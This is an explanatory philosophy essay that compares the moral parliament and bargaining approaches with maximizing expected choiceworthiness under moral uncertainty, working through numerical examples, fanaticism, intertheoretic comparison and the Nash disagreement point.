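# Objections to the moral parliament, and how it compares with maximizing expected choiceworthiness

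## The two procedures and the case for a parliament

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral claims or theories are true, as opposed to uncertainty about ordinary facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with the example of Alice, who has £20 and can spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know these facts and still not know what she ought to do, because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers. Catholic theologians argued about such cases in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but philosophers returned to the problem in earnest only towards the end of the twentieth. Some of them deny that there is a problem, because they think what you ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever you believe about them. Most who write on the subject assume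 that your moral doubts do affect what you ought to do, and try to work out how.

Your credence in a moral theory is your degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to that theory. One proposal is to average each option's choiceworthiness across theories, weighted by your credence in each, and choose the option with the highest average. Another is to imagine a parliament in which delegates for each theory bargain and vote, and do what they would decide.

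### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

The averaging rule is called maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. If you have credences p₁, p₂, … pₙ in n theories, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on theory i, then

EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(A)

and you should choose an option for which this sum is highest. The rule copies expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under ordinary uncertainty, with theories in place of possible states of the world.

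*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) gives a numerical example. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. If Susan gives Anne the whole vial, Anne will survive with a welfare level of 50. If she gives it all to Charlotte, Charlotte will survive at 100. If she gives each of them half, both will survive at 49. Susan is sure that one should add welfare up, but she thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare.

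| | Chimpanzees count for nothing (0.5) | Chimpanzees count fully (0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting wins easily, even though another option is slightly better on each theory and Susan is therefore certain that splitting is not the best option. If p is her credence that chimpanzees count fully, splitting scores 49 + 49p, against 50 for Anne and 100p for Charlotte, so it stays ahead for any p between about 2% and 96%.

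The main argument for MEC is that moral doubt seems to be like other kinds of doubt. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a bet that pays $1 if the 1000th digit of π is a 7. The answer is a necessary truth, as moral truths presumably are, yet someone who has not worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for the bet. They also describe a woman who wonders whether chickens are persons and cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience (an empirical matter) or what makes something a person (a moral one). It would be strange if she had to settle which it was before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

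### Two charges

Susan's sum works because both theories use the same unit, human welfare, but theories often share no unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes someone who can kill one person to save five, and who divides her credence evenly between classical utilitarianism (maximize total welfare) and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. MEC favours killing if the net four lives saved count for more on the first theory than the forbidden killing does on the second. Deciding this requires an intertheoretic comparison, a judgement that a difference between options matters more on one theory than on another, and no method for making one is widely accepted.

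The other charge is fanaticism, meaning that a theory in which you have almost no credence can determine your choice because the stakes are enormous if it is true. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a theory on which killing any animal, even a tiny insect by accident, is as bad as killing a human. Suppose you give this theory one chance in a thousand, and a long drive kills a hundred insects. In expectation, the drive is then a tenth as bad as killing a human, so you should probably stay at home.

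### The parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) sketched the parliament in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty*, while working on the problem with Toby Ord. He doubted that one could simply apply expected utility theory to moral uncertainty. Many moral theories reject maximizing, and even two theories that accept it can be hard to combine. For example, an act might raise total happiness by 5 units and lower average happiness by 2, and it is unclear how someone undecided between total and average utilitarianism should weigh those figures.

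His alternative has each theory send delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain with one another for support on various issues, then vote, and you act on the result. Bostrom also has the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, so that a bloc with 51% cannot ignore everyone else. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so you never act on an option that won by chance with fewer votes.

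His example is someone with 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in moral egoism, the view that you should serve only your own interests. The parliament would mostly back egoistic actions but defer to utilitarianism on matters that are especially important by utilitarian standards. The person might donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom called the idea "a kind of metaphor" and conceded that it was "a bit under-determined".

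Newberry and Ord turned the sketch into something closer to a procedure. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before the vote, delegates may trade support on one motion for support on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. They bargain in the belief that the vote will follow "proportional chances" rules, under which each option's probability of winning is its share of the ballots. As in Bostrom's sketch, this is a deception, and the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord tentatively favour this version among a family of possible parliaments. Other versions use bargaining models. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use the Nash bargaining solution, a formula for selecting one of the many agreements bargainers could reach. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) have since developed another model in *Moral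 Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*.

Bostrom's egoist is a convenient case for testing whether this helps with the two charges, once the options have scores. Each column uses its own theory's scale, and the numbers are invented.

| | Egoism (90 delegates) | Utilitarianism (10 delegates) |
|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Give a tenth of your income | 95 | 30 |
| Give everything | 0 | 100 |

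If the two sides make no deal, the delegates expect a 90% chance of the first option and a 10% chance of the last. That is worth 90 to the egoists and 10 to the utilitarians. If everyone votes for the tenth option, the egoists get 95 and the utilitarians get 30, so both sides have a reason to agree.

Multiplying every utilitarian score by a thousand leaves the deal exactly as attractive to the utilitarian delegates, who now compare 30,000 with 10,000 instead of 30 with 10. There are also still ten of them. Under MEC, however, the ranking changes. With the original scores, giving nothing comes first, at 90 against 88.5 for giving a tenth. With the enlarged scores, giving everything comes first, at 10,000, even though the person's credences are the same and only the way the two scales line up has changed.

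A theory's power in the parliament depends only on credence, so nobody needs to compare scales across theories, and higher stakes don't give a theory more delegates. Stakes still matter within a theory, because its delegates can give way on issues where its stakes are low and use their influence where they are high. Newberry and Ord conclude only that the parliament is "arguably less vulnerable" on both counts.

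They also argue that the parliament is better at finding compromises. Suppose option A scores 10 on one theory and 1 on the other, and option B scores 1 and 10. Each is barely tolerable on one of the theories. MEC would never choose an option C that scores 5 on both, though it might seem the decent choice, because the better of A and B averages at least 5.5 however the theories are weighted. If C scored 6 on both, it would win only if the weights of the two theories (credence times scale) were within a ratio of five to four.

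Newberry and Ord's own voting rule provides part of this advantage. It does not help the C that scores 5, because in a lottery between A and B at least one side expects 5.5 or more, and delegates who go by expected scores would refuse the deal. It does help the C that scores 6. With 70 delegates for the first theory and 30 for the second, the expected scores without a deal are 7.3 and 3.7. If 40 delegates vote for A and 60 for C, those rise to 7.6 and 4.0, so both sides gain. C then wins with the most votes, whereas MEC, with the scales taken at face value, ranks A above C by 7.3 to 6. The larger party agreed because it believed a lottery would decide the outcome, but it ends up with 6, less than the 7.3 it expected without a deal.

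### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord apply the rules to a restaurant order. Kira can have pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry, listed here from best to worst for her own welfare. She divides her credence among four views. According to Human Welfare, only human welfare counts. According to Vertebrate Welfare, the welfare of pigs counts too, but that of clams is negligible. According to Animal Welfare, the welfare of all animals counts, including clams. According to No Pork, eating pork is never permissible.

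| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Credence that it is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | permissible | wrong | wrong | wrong | 40% |
| Linguine | wrong | permissible | wrong | permissible | 50% |
| Lentil curry | wrong | wrong | permissible | permissible | 30% |

The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, is to do what the theory you find most probable permits. Under this rule, Kira orders the pork pie. But its verdict depends on how you count theories. Someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants, and 10% in egoism would have to live as an egoist. Johan Gustafsson, who had defended the rule in 2014, withdrew his support in 2022, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Another rule, My Favourite Option, is to choose whatever is most likely to be permissible, which for Kira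 is the linguine. This avoids the counting problem. Both rules ignore stakes, so a slightly duller dinner and the slaughter of a creature that matters morally both count simply as "wrong".

Newberry and Ord think MEC would plausibly favour the lentil curry, because it is the only dish that avoids every serious wrong on Kira's list, but they acknowledge that the case has too little structure for a formal verdict. The answer depends heavily on the values one fills in. If we set aside the pork pie, we can suppose that the linguine is one unit better than the curry on the three welfare views, which together have 80% of Kira's credence, and c units worse on Animal Welfare, which has 10%, because of the harm to the clams. No Pork is neutral between the two dishes. The curry then wins only if c is greater than 8. It may be, but that depends on a judgement about how bad the harm to the clams is.

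The parliament's verdict is even less determinate. Of Kira's 100 delegates, 60 are firmly against the pork pie, ten are firmly against the clam linguine and nobody is firmly against the curry, so Newberry and Ord judge that negotiation would most plausibly end with curry. But curry is the worst of the three dishes according to Human Welfare, whose 40 delegates gain nothing by voting for it unless they get something in return on another decision, and the case contains no other decision. Suppose they vote for pork pie, while the Vertebrate Welfare delegates vote for linguine and the Animal Welfare delegates for curry. If the 20 No Pork delegates choose linguine, it wins with 50 votes. If they choose curry, the count is 40 for pork pie and 30 for each of the others, and Kira gets the dish that 60 delegates wanted to stop. Delegates who knew that the largest vote wins would unite behind one porkless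 dish to prevent this, but these delegates believe that the dish is chosen by a lottery, in which a vote for either porkless dish cuts the chance of pork by the same amount.

### The position of *Moral Uncertainty*

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give the fullest defence of MEC in their book. They recommend it only where theories specify how much better one option is than another and those amounts are comparable across theories. They think such comparisons are often possible. Where they are not, they recommend voting instead.

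If theories only rank options, the proposed method is the Borda Rule. In its simplest form, it gives an option one point for every option it outranks on a theory and weights the points by credence. In one example, a judge is confident that the defendant is innocent and knows that a crowd will riot if he goes free. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal; 34% in one that ranks retrial, acquittal, conviction; and 31% in one that ranks acquittal, retrial, conviction. Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she should convict. The Borda scores are 134 for a retrial, 96 for acquittal and 70 for conviction.

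If theories give amounts but share no scale, the authors use variance voting, which equalizes the variance of the theories' scores and then averages them. They combine the three rules into one for the usual case, in which a person has some credence in theories of every kind, and describe the result as an extension of MEC.

So the book also treats theories as voters weighted by credence, but its rules add up scores and don't allow bargaining. Ord co-wrote the book, and his paper with Newberry fits MEC into its own framework in much the same way, as a parliament in which members score every option, the highest total wins, and deals and strategic voting are forbidden.

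## How the rules fix the outcome: indeterminacy, arbitrariness and the counting of theories

A moral parliament gives no verdict until someone has chosen its rules, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one set of rules over another. Bostrom's sketch had the delegates bargain and vote but left most of the procedure open. In a follow-up comment, reproduced in the 2014 LessWrong discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, he added that he and Ord had not defined how the agenda is set. They also wanted to forbid blackmail among the delegates but had no full account of what the ban would cover.

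The agenda alone can decide the outcome. In Bostrom's example, 90 egoist delegates and 10 utilitarians could all agree that the person should give away a tenth of their income. If nobody proposes that option, the egoists outvote the utilitarians and the person gives nothing.

In the abstract of their published paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the parliamentary approach "extremely underspecified", so nobody can tell how it would behave on the points people care about. Newberry and Ord concede that specifying a parliament fully and acceptably may be about as hard as solving the problem of ideal governance. Defenders of MEC can borrow from expected utility theory, but political theory has no accepted design for a parliament. Newberry and Ord regard this as a challenge, not a decisive objection. In their own version, they use common sense to set the agenda.

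### Deceiving the delegates

Because the delegates are imaginary, we can stipulate that they believe a lottery decides the outcome, whereas real legislators would soon notice that it doesn't. Newberry and Ord suggest that similar stipulations could deal with other defects of voting systems, such as the incentive to misreport one's preferences.

As with Kira's pork pie, delegates who expect a lottery have no reason to unite against an option they dislike. Suppose that 90 of 100 delegates represent ten similar theories, nine delegates to each. Each theory has its own favourite among ten nearly identical options, and all ten theories regard an eleventh option, X, as a disaster. The other ten delegates want X. Each group votes for its favourite, so X wins with ten votes to nine for each of the other options. You then have to do X, although you are 90% sure that it is a disaster and a real lottery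 would have given it only a 10% chance.

Contributors to the LessWrong discussion proposed two repairs for votes with many options. One is approval voting, in which delegates may support as many options as they like. The other is a series of elimination rounds in which delegates forget each round before the next. X would lose under either repair here. But approval voting changes how much a vote counts in the imagined lottery that gives delegates their incentive to compromise, and the forgetting is another stipulation that needs to be justified.

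### The Nash formula and where bargaining starts

Bargaining models replace the imagined debate with a formula. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt choose the option a, which may be a lottery between other options, that maximizes

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ

Here uᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of a on theory i, and pᵢ is your credence in that theory. The term dᵢ is the value, on theory i, of the disagreement point, the outcome assumed to follow if the bargainers fail to agree. An option is a candidate only if it is at least as good as the disagreement point on every theory. This rule is the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution. The symmetric version leaves out the exponents.

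Multiplying the gains favours even divisions. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, gains of 4 and 4 (product 16) beat gains of 2 and 6 (product 12), although both pairs add up to 8. John Nash showed in 1950 that the symmetric formula is the only one that meets four conditions: rescaling a party's scores changes nothing, no available option is better for one party and worse for none, identically placed parties fare equally, and removing an unchosen option makes no difference.

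Nash's conditions don't specify the disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining fails. When a firm and a union bargain, there is usually a fact about what that outcome would be. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obvious equivalent for moral theories in one person's head, so they propose looking for a point that leads to satisfactory verdicts. One candidate is the worst available outcome according to each theory. Another is the random dictator point, the expected result of a lottery in which each theory gets its favourite option with probability equal to its credence. They also mention defaults such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

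Their example of a grant-maker called Abdullah shows what can go wrong with the worst outcome. He is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans, and he has four applications to consider.

| | All species | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

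Nobody would fund the rat research, since it is worse than cash transfers on both theories. Suppose Abdullah's credences are equal. If he ignores the rat research, the worst outcomes are 10 and 0, and the Nash formula selects disease eradication, with gains of 5 and 9. If he includes it, the first theory's worst outcome drops to −50. The gains from disease eradication become 65 and 9, with a product of 585, while those from cash transfers are 60 and 10, with a product of 600, so the formula now selects cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that one can prevent this change by taking the worst outcome only over options that no other option beats on every theory.

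Hopeless options don't affect the random dictator point, but the point is undefined when a theory has several equal favourites that other theories value differently. Outside defaults can be very unfair. If a standing order already sends your whole budget to a cause favoured by a theory in which you have 10% credence, that theory's delegates can only lose from a change, so they keep the whole budget.

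### One budget, several answers

An invented example shows how much the starting point matters. You have 90% credence in theory 1 and 10% in theory 2, and each favours a different cause. If a share s of your budget goes to theory 1's cause and the rest to theory 2's, the result is worth √s on theory 1 and √(1 − s) on theory 2, so each extra pound does less good than the one before. The random dictator lottery is worth 0.9 on theory 1 and 0.1 on theory 2. If neither cause gets anything, both values are zero, which is also the worst outcome on each theory.

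| Disagreement point | Theory 2's share, symmetric Nash | Theory 2's share, asymmetric Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | 8.4% | 2.6% |
| Nothing for either cause | 50% | 10% |
| Budget split 90 to 10 | 10% | 10% |

Starting from the lottery, theory 2's delegates would accept as little as 1% of the budget, because √0.01 is 0.1, and theory 1's delegates would give up as much as 19%, because √0.81 is 0.9. Both sides prefer any split between these limits to the lottery, so the result depends on the formula. The symmetric version of Nash's solution maximizes (√s − 0.9) × (√(1 − s) − 0.1), which peaks when s is about 0.916, leaving about 8.4% for theory 2's cause. Adding the exponents moves the peak to about 0.974, which leaves about 2.6%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rival to Nash's, gives both sides the same fraction of the largest gain each could get, which leaves 8.7%. Switching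 from the symmetric Nash solution to this one therefore matters less than adding the exponents or changing the starting point.

Contributors to the LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether to include the exponents. One thought that the two sides should bargain as equals from the random dictator point, because that point already favours the more probable theory, and that extra weight was appropriate only from a neutral starting point. On that view, the calculation that gives 2.6% counts credence twice.

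MEC is no more determinate in this example, because its user must decide how much a unit on one theory's scale matters relative to a unit on the other's, much as the bargaining theorist must supply a disagreement point. If the units matter equally, theory 2's cause gets 1.2%. If a unit on theory 2's scale matters three times as much as a unit on theory 1's, that cause gets 10%, and if it matters nine times as much, the cause gets half.

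The 10% that asymmetric Nash gives when it starts from zero depends on the two value curves having the same shape. Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, considers a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. The first theory is risk-averse, with value rising as the square root of the money its cause receives, and the second is risk-neutral. Asymmetric Nash then gives global health about half the money if bargaining starts from the random dictator point, and about 43% if it starts from the worst outcomes, because a risk-averse party settles for less to avoid getting nothing. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should cost its cause money, and it is hard to think of one.

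### The moral marketplace

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a different starting point, the proportional split in the last row of the table. In their moral marketplace, each theory has a representative who owns a share of your resources equal to your credence in the theory. She may spend it on anything you could, or make contracts with the other representatives. She signs a contract only if it is better, on her theory, than everyone spending separately. If several contracts meet this condition, the symmetric Nash formula determines which one the representatives sign.

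The representatives have nothing to trade in the budget example, because any move away from the 90–10 split is worse for one side. Trade matters in the paper's example of Jane, who gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. The utilitarian representative would fund a fertility programme and the anti-natalist a contraception programme, and the two would cancel out. Malaria nets do some good on both theories. If the stalemate scores 0 and spending everything on nets scores 3 on each theory, the representatives will agree to put all of Jane's money into nets.

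For choices that cannot be divided, the representatives hold lottery tickets in proportion to credence and may make contracts before the draw. In the paper's example, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. You give equal credence to Peter Singer's view that the animals count equally and Shelly Kagan's view that a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
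|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 |

A coin toss between the two favourites is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft, which saves some of each, is better than the toss on both views, so the representatives agree to it.

Sometimes no contract is possible, as when you have 10% credence that you should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. You could run the lottery and push him if the 10% ticket wins, or you could follow the likeliest result and leave him alone. One author finds randomizing plausible in such cases, while another finds it "wildly unattractive". But always following the likeliest result brings back the problem of option X. If ten similar theories each hold 9% of the tickets and cannot agree on a contract, a disliked theory with 10% prevails.

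The authors answer the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that their disagreement point follows from property rights. In a market, people start with entitlements and keep what they own if they make no deal. Lloyd defends the starting point in the same way and rejects the suggestion of simply picking whatever point gives satisfactory verdicts. He compares moral uncertainty to scarcity. A society with too few resources to satisfy everyone can give each person a fair share and let people trade.

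This is a better reason than the other candidates have, but it is incomplete. A market takes the first distribution of property as given, and someone still has to explain why a 10% chance of being true entitles a theory to 10% of your money. Kaczmarek and colleagues also set out to vindicate the intuition that donors should split their giving in proportion to credence, but giving each theory a proportional share at the start already assumes that intuition. For indivisible choices, a draw with tickets in proportion to credence is the random dictator lottery, one of the points Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had already listed, so the defence distinguishes the marketplace only when there is something to divide.

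### A parliament in software

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built a Moral Parliament Tool that lets users change the rules while keeping the same delegates. The delegates represent worldviews, each a bundle of moral commitments and attitudes to risk. In one exercise, it used a 2019 survey to model the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can. Two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians, and a quarter of these utilitarians were negative utilitarians, who care about preventing suffering but not about creating pleasure. The delegates had nine hypothetical projects to fund, three each in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risk.

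| Rule | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Catastrophic risk |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Spread across areas, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace and Nash bargaining | Spread most widely |

The marketplace and Nash bargaining gave very similar results. In the tool, both start by giving each worldview its share of the budget. Nash bargaining then allows deals between worldviews, but these evidently changed little.

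The rules also differ in how they respond to changes in empirical assumptions. In a parliament that represented every worldview equally, Rethink Priorities increased the assumed scale of a project to raise awareness of existential threats tenfold. MEC and Nash bargaining then favoured the project, but approval voting did not. Sometimes the choice of rule matters less. In a bioethics version of the tool, Borda and ranked-choice voting both selected vaccine outreach.

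### Threats

Bostrom's wish to forbid blackmail is hard to satisfy. In the *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky worried that delegates could gain leverage by threatening to do something that others think terrible. One reply was to give the delegates no intelligence and let a fixed algorithm decide which deals they accept. The Nash formula is such an algorithm, but threats can still affect its result through the disagreement point.

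Suppose again that you have 90% credence in theory 1 and 10% in theory 2. Option A scores 100 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2, option F scores 0 and 100, and option C scores 0 and 90. Starting from the random dictator point, both Nash formulas select a lottery with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of F. Now let F score −1,000 on theory 1. The random dictator point is then worth −10 to theory 1, down from 90, so its delegates will accept a lower chance of A to avoid F. Asymmetric Nash now gives A a 79% chance and C the other 21%, while symmetric Nash gives A only 39%. Theory 2 gains in both cases, only because its favourite option became worse on the theory you think is nine times as likely. No delegate has made a threat, so banning threats would not prevent this.

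Property rights do not remove the difficulty either. In Lloyd's example of his market, someone knows embarrassing facts about you and has a legal right to repeat them. That person can sell you a promise of silence, and Lloyd counts the sale as a gain for both sides. A representative could likewise take payment for not spending her share on something that the other representatives abhor. A rule against blackmail would have to specify which of these sales are legitimate, and credences cannot determine that.

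### Counting theories

Newberry and Ord argue that their parliament avoids My Favourite Theory's counting problem because delegates vote as individuals. Whether 90 utilitarian delegates represent one theory or ten makes no difference, as long as all ten theories agree about the choice at hand. But if the ten differ slightly about which option is best, they can lose to option X, with the same numbers that cause the problem for My Favourite Theory.

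Asymmetric Nash does better. If you split a theory with credence 0.9 into two identical copies with credence 0.45 each, the formula multiplies two equal gains, each raised to the power 0.45, which gives the original gain raised to the power 0.9. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence. Near-copies cause little trouble if the disagreement point stays fixed, because theories with almost the same scores contribute almost the same gains.

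Symmetric Nash lacks this property, so its result can change even when you have learned nothing about morality. In the budget example, splitting theory 1 into nine equal copies leaves the random dictator point unchanged, but theory 1's gain now appears nine times in the product. Theory 2's share falls from 8.4% to 2.6%, the same as the asymmetric result. Splitting theory 2 into nine copies instead raises its share to 16.3%.

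Kaczmarek and colleagues use the symmetric formula and say in a note that the difference is unimportant for their purposes. That is true of the budget, where there is nothing to bargain over. But in the mineshaft case, dividing Singer's view into nine identical versions and allowing contracts that involve chance changes the bargain from blocking neither shaft for certain to a one-in-eight chance of saving the canaries instead. They could avoid this by including the exponents, which would leave their proportional split of the budget unchanged.

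There is also a natural reason for the exponents. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion pointed out that if the bargainers are individual delegates and not whole theories, the product contains one factor per delegate, so each theory's gain is automatically raised to a power proportional to its credence. But anyone who accepts this and also starts from the random dictator point must accept the 2.6%, because that counts credence twice, once in the lottery and again in the exponents. Starting from the worst outcomes avoids the double counting, but it lets a theory's attitude to risk change its share.

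## Stakes, fanaticism and comparisons between theories

A parliament that gives theories power only in proportion to credence protects you from improbable theories with enormous stakes. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion described a case in which the same feature does harm. You have a single decision, between options A and B. On theory 1, A is vastly worse than B. On theory 2, which you find slightly more probable, A is slightly better. The delegates have nothing to trade, so the majority votes for A, and you risk a disaster for almost no benefit.

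The contributor saw three possible responses. The first was to rule out such cases, but people do face isolated, important decisions, for example on their deathbeds. The second was to accept A, which seemed "pretty terrible". The third was to let the strength of the delegates' feelings count. Someone else suggested adding dummy bills that nobody would carry out, so that theory 1's delegates would have something to offer in return for B. That might work, but whoever writes the dummy bills would then decide the outcome.

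Bargaining formulas do little better. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that if there are only two options and bargaining starts from each theory's worst outcome, asymmetric Nash selects the random dictator lottery. If you have 51% credence in a theory that prefers A and 49% in one that prefers B, you get a 51% chance of A, however bad A is on the second theory. The formula treats each theory's scores as having no natural unit. With two options, you can always set the better one at 1 and the worse one at 0, so the formula cannot distinguish a disastrous difference between them from a trivial one.

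A third option changes this. Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) on the two theories. If bargaining starts from each theory's worst outcome, asymmetric Nash selects the middle option at any credence between 30% and 70%. If the middle option scored only 0.4 on each theory, an even lottery between the other two would be better on both, and no bargain would include it. So the formula responds to how much one difference matters compared with others on the same theory, but it cannot respond to how stakes compare across theories.

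A moral parliament can often take stakes into account using only how much each theory cares about one issue relative to others, without comparing stakes between theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% that it is as bad as cannibalism, who only slightly prefers the taste of meat. If the parliament has many issues to settle, the 60% of delegates who think eating meat is fine can give it up in return for something they care about more, but they have no reason to do so if dinner is the only decision.

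### Multiplying a theory by ten

Kaczmarek and colleagues count indifference to scale as a merit, and they illustrate it with Jane's choice between fertility, contraception and malaria nets. If she spends shares f, c and m of her savings on the three, the choiceworthiness of her gift on total utilitarianism and on anti-natalism is

CW₁ = 10f − 10c + 3m

CW₂ = −10f + 10c + 3m

Bargaining starts from an even split between fertility and contraception, which is worth 0 on both theories. The Nash formula therefore maximizes CW₁ × CW₂, which equals 9m² − 100(f − c)² and is highest when all the money goes to nets. MEC also recommends giving all the money to nets, because Jane's credences are equal, so expected choiceworthiness is the average of the two scores, 3m.

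Multiplying every anti-natalist score by ten makes the Nash product ten times as large for every way of dividing the money, so nets still win. But the average becomes −45f + 45c + 16.5m, so MEC gives everything to contraception, which scores 45 against 16.5 for nets. Any multiplier above about 1.9 would produce the same switch.

It is unclear which rule this favours, because it is unclear what the multiplication means. It may only change the notation, like measuring a table in decimetres instead of metres. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, calls this the Scale Problem. A theory's scores can be written in many equivalent ways, and nothing in the theory selects one, but what MEC recommends depends on which you use. Makins would instead score an option by how much you would desire it if you supposed the theory true.

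MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think that multiplying all of a theory's values by a constant can produce a distinct theory. In their example, Sophie believes that her family's welfare counts for more than that of strangers, but begins to suspect that everyone counts equally. The impartial view could raise strangers to her family's level or lower her family to theirs. Both versions rank every option in the same order and in the same proportions, but more is at stake on the version that raises strangers. MacAskill and his coauthors think that which version Sophie should take seriously depends on why she began to doubt her view. She should take the first seriously if it struck her as arbitrary whom she happens to be related to, and the second if the simplicity of impartiality attracted her.

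To use invented numbers, suppose a relative counted ten times as much as a stranger on Sophie's old view, and she can help either one relative or three strangers.

| | Old view | Impartial, strangers raised | Impartial, family lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help one relative | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Help three strangers | 3 | 30 | 3 |

If Sophie divides her credence equally between the old view and one impartial version, MEC favors helping the strangers when they have moved up (16.5 against 10) and the relative when her family has moved down (5.5 against 3). Nash, starting from the worst outcomes, gives her an even lottery in both cases. If Sophie's reasons do settle how much is at stake, Nash ignores information she has.

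### Is fanaticism worth avoiding?

Jane's case is a poor test of fanaticism because she has 50% credence in anti-natalism. The same paper has a better one, in which you choose between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation will save one child's life with your donation, while an "Against Hell Foundation" converts people to a religion that you almost completely disbelieve. According to that religion, saving a soul is astronomically more valuable than saving a life, so under MEC a minute credence in it can be enough to redirect your donation. In the moral marketplace, the religion's representative controls only a minute share of the money.

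Makins describes this kind of swamping and sensitivity to stakes as two sides of the same coin. People want high stakes to sway the decision in some cases but not in others, and credence alone does not separate those cases. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that someone almost certain of consequentialism may be right to balk at killing one person for a somewhat greater good, because of a lingering doubt. In an isolated choice, a parliament would ignore that doubt just as it ignores the Against Hell Foundation.

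The protection also covers only moral doubt. In another of their examples, Heiyau is almost sure that insects are not sentient, but about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to them. Whether insects are sentient looks like a factual question, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every theory maximizes expected utility under factual uncertainty. A delegate for a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures would therefore back the insects too. A parliament would restrain Heiyau only if she doubted that insect suffering matters morally, whereas MEC treats both kinds of doubt the same way.

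This helps the main defence of MEC in *Moral Uncertainty*. In the book's example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a mildly harmful lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutism on which lying is never permissible. If lying is infinitely wrong on absolutism, MEC forbids the lie however small his credence in that view. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord refuse to say that he should have no credence in absolutism, because he can imagine evidence that would support it. They also concede that he should have some credence in a view on which it is infinitely wrong not to save the lives, and that for any option anyone faces, one should have some credence in a view on which it is infinitely wrong. With infinities on both sides, expected choiceworthiness is undefined and MEC recommends nothing.

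They reply that expected utility theory breaks down in the same way if you give any credence to an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. Nobody has a fully satisfactory answer to that problem, but they expect the best answer to work for moral uncertainty as well. They also make two suggestions specific to moral theories. One is to treat absolutism as a bare ranking of options and use the Borda Rule. The other is to scale the theories so that lying is equally bad on both, instead of saving a life being equally good on both. Saving lives then only breaks ties on absolutism. On the book's figures, Doug should lie if his credence in utilitarianism scaled this way is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. Neither suggestion obviously helps when the stakes are finite but huge, so the defence rests mostly on the parallel with ordinary uncertainty.

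Avoiding fanaticism also has a drawback. The philosopher Nick Beckstead has argued that any decision theory that avoids it is timid, meaning that in some cases no increase in a payoff, however large, can outweigh a tiny reduction in its probability. Suppose you are certain to save one life and can swap this for a 99% chance of saving a thousand. You can then keep swapping, each time multiplying the probability by 0.99 and the number of lives by a thousand. After 2,000 swaps, you have about two chances in a billion of saving an unimaginable number of people. If every swap is an improvement, the final gamble is better than saving one life for certain, unless you deny that "better than" is transitive (that if x is better than y and y is better than z, x is better than z). To avoid both conclusions, you must deny that every swap is an improvement.

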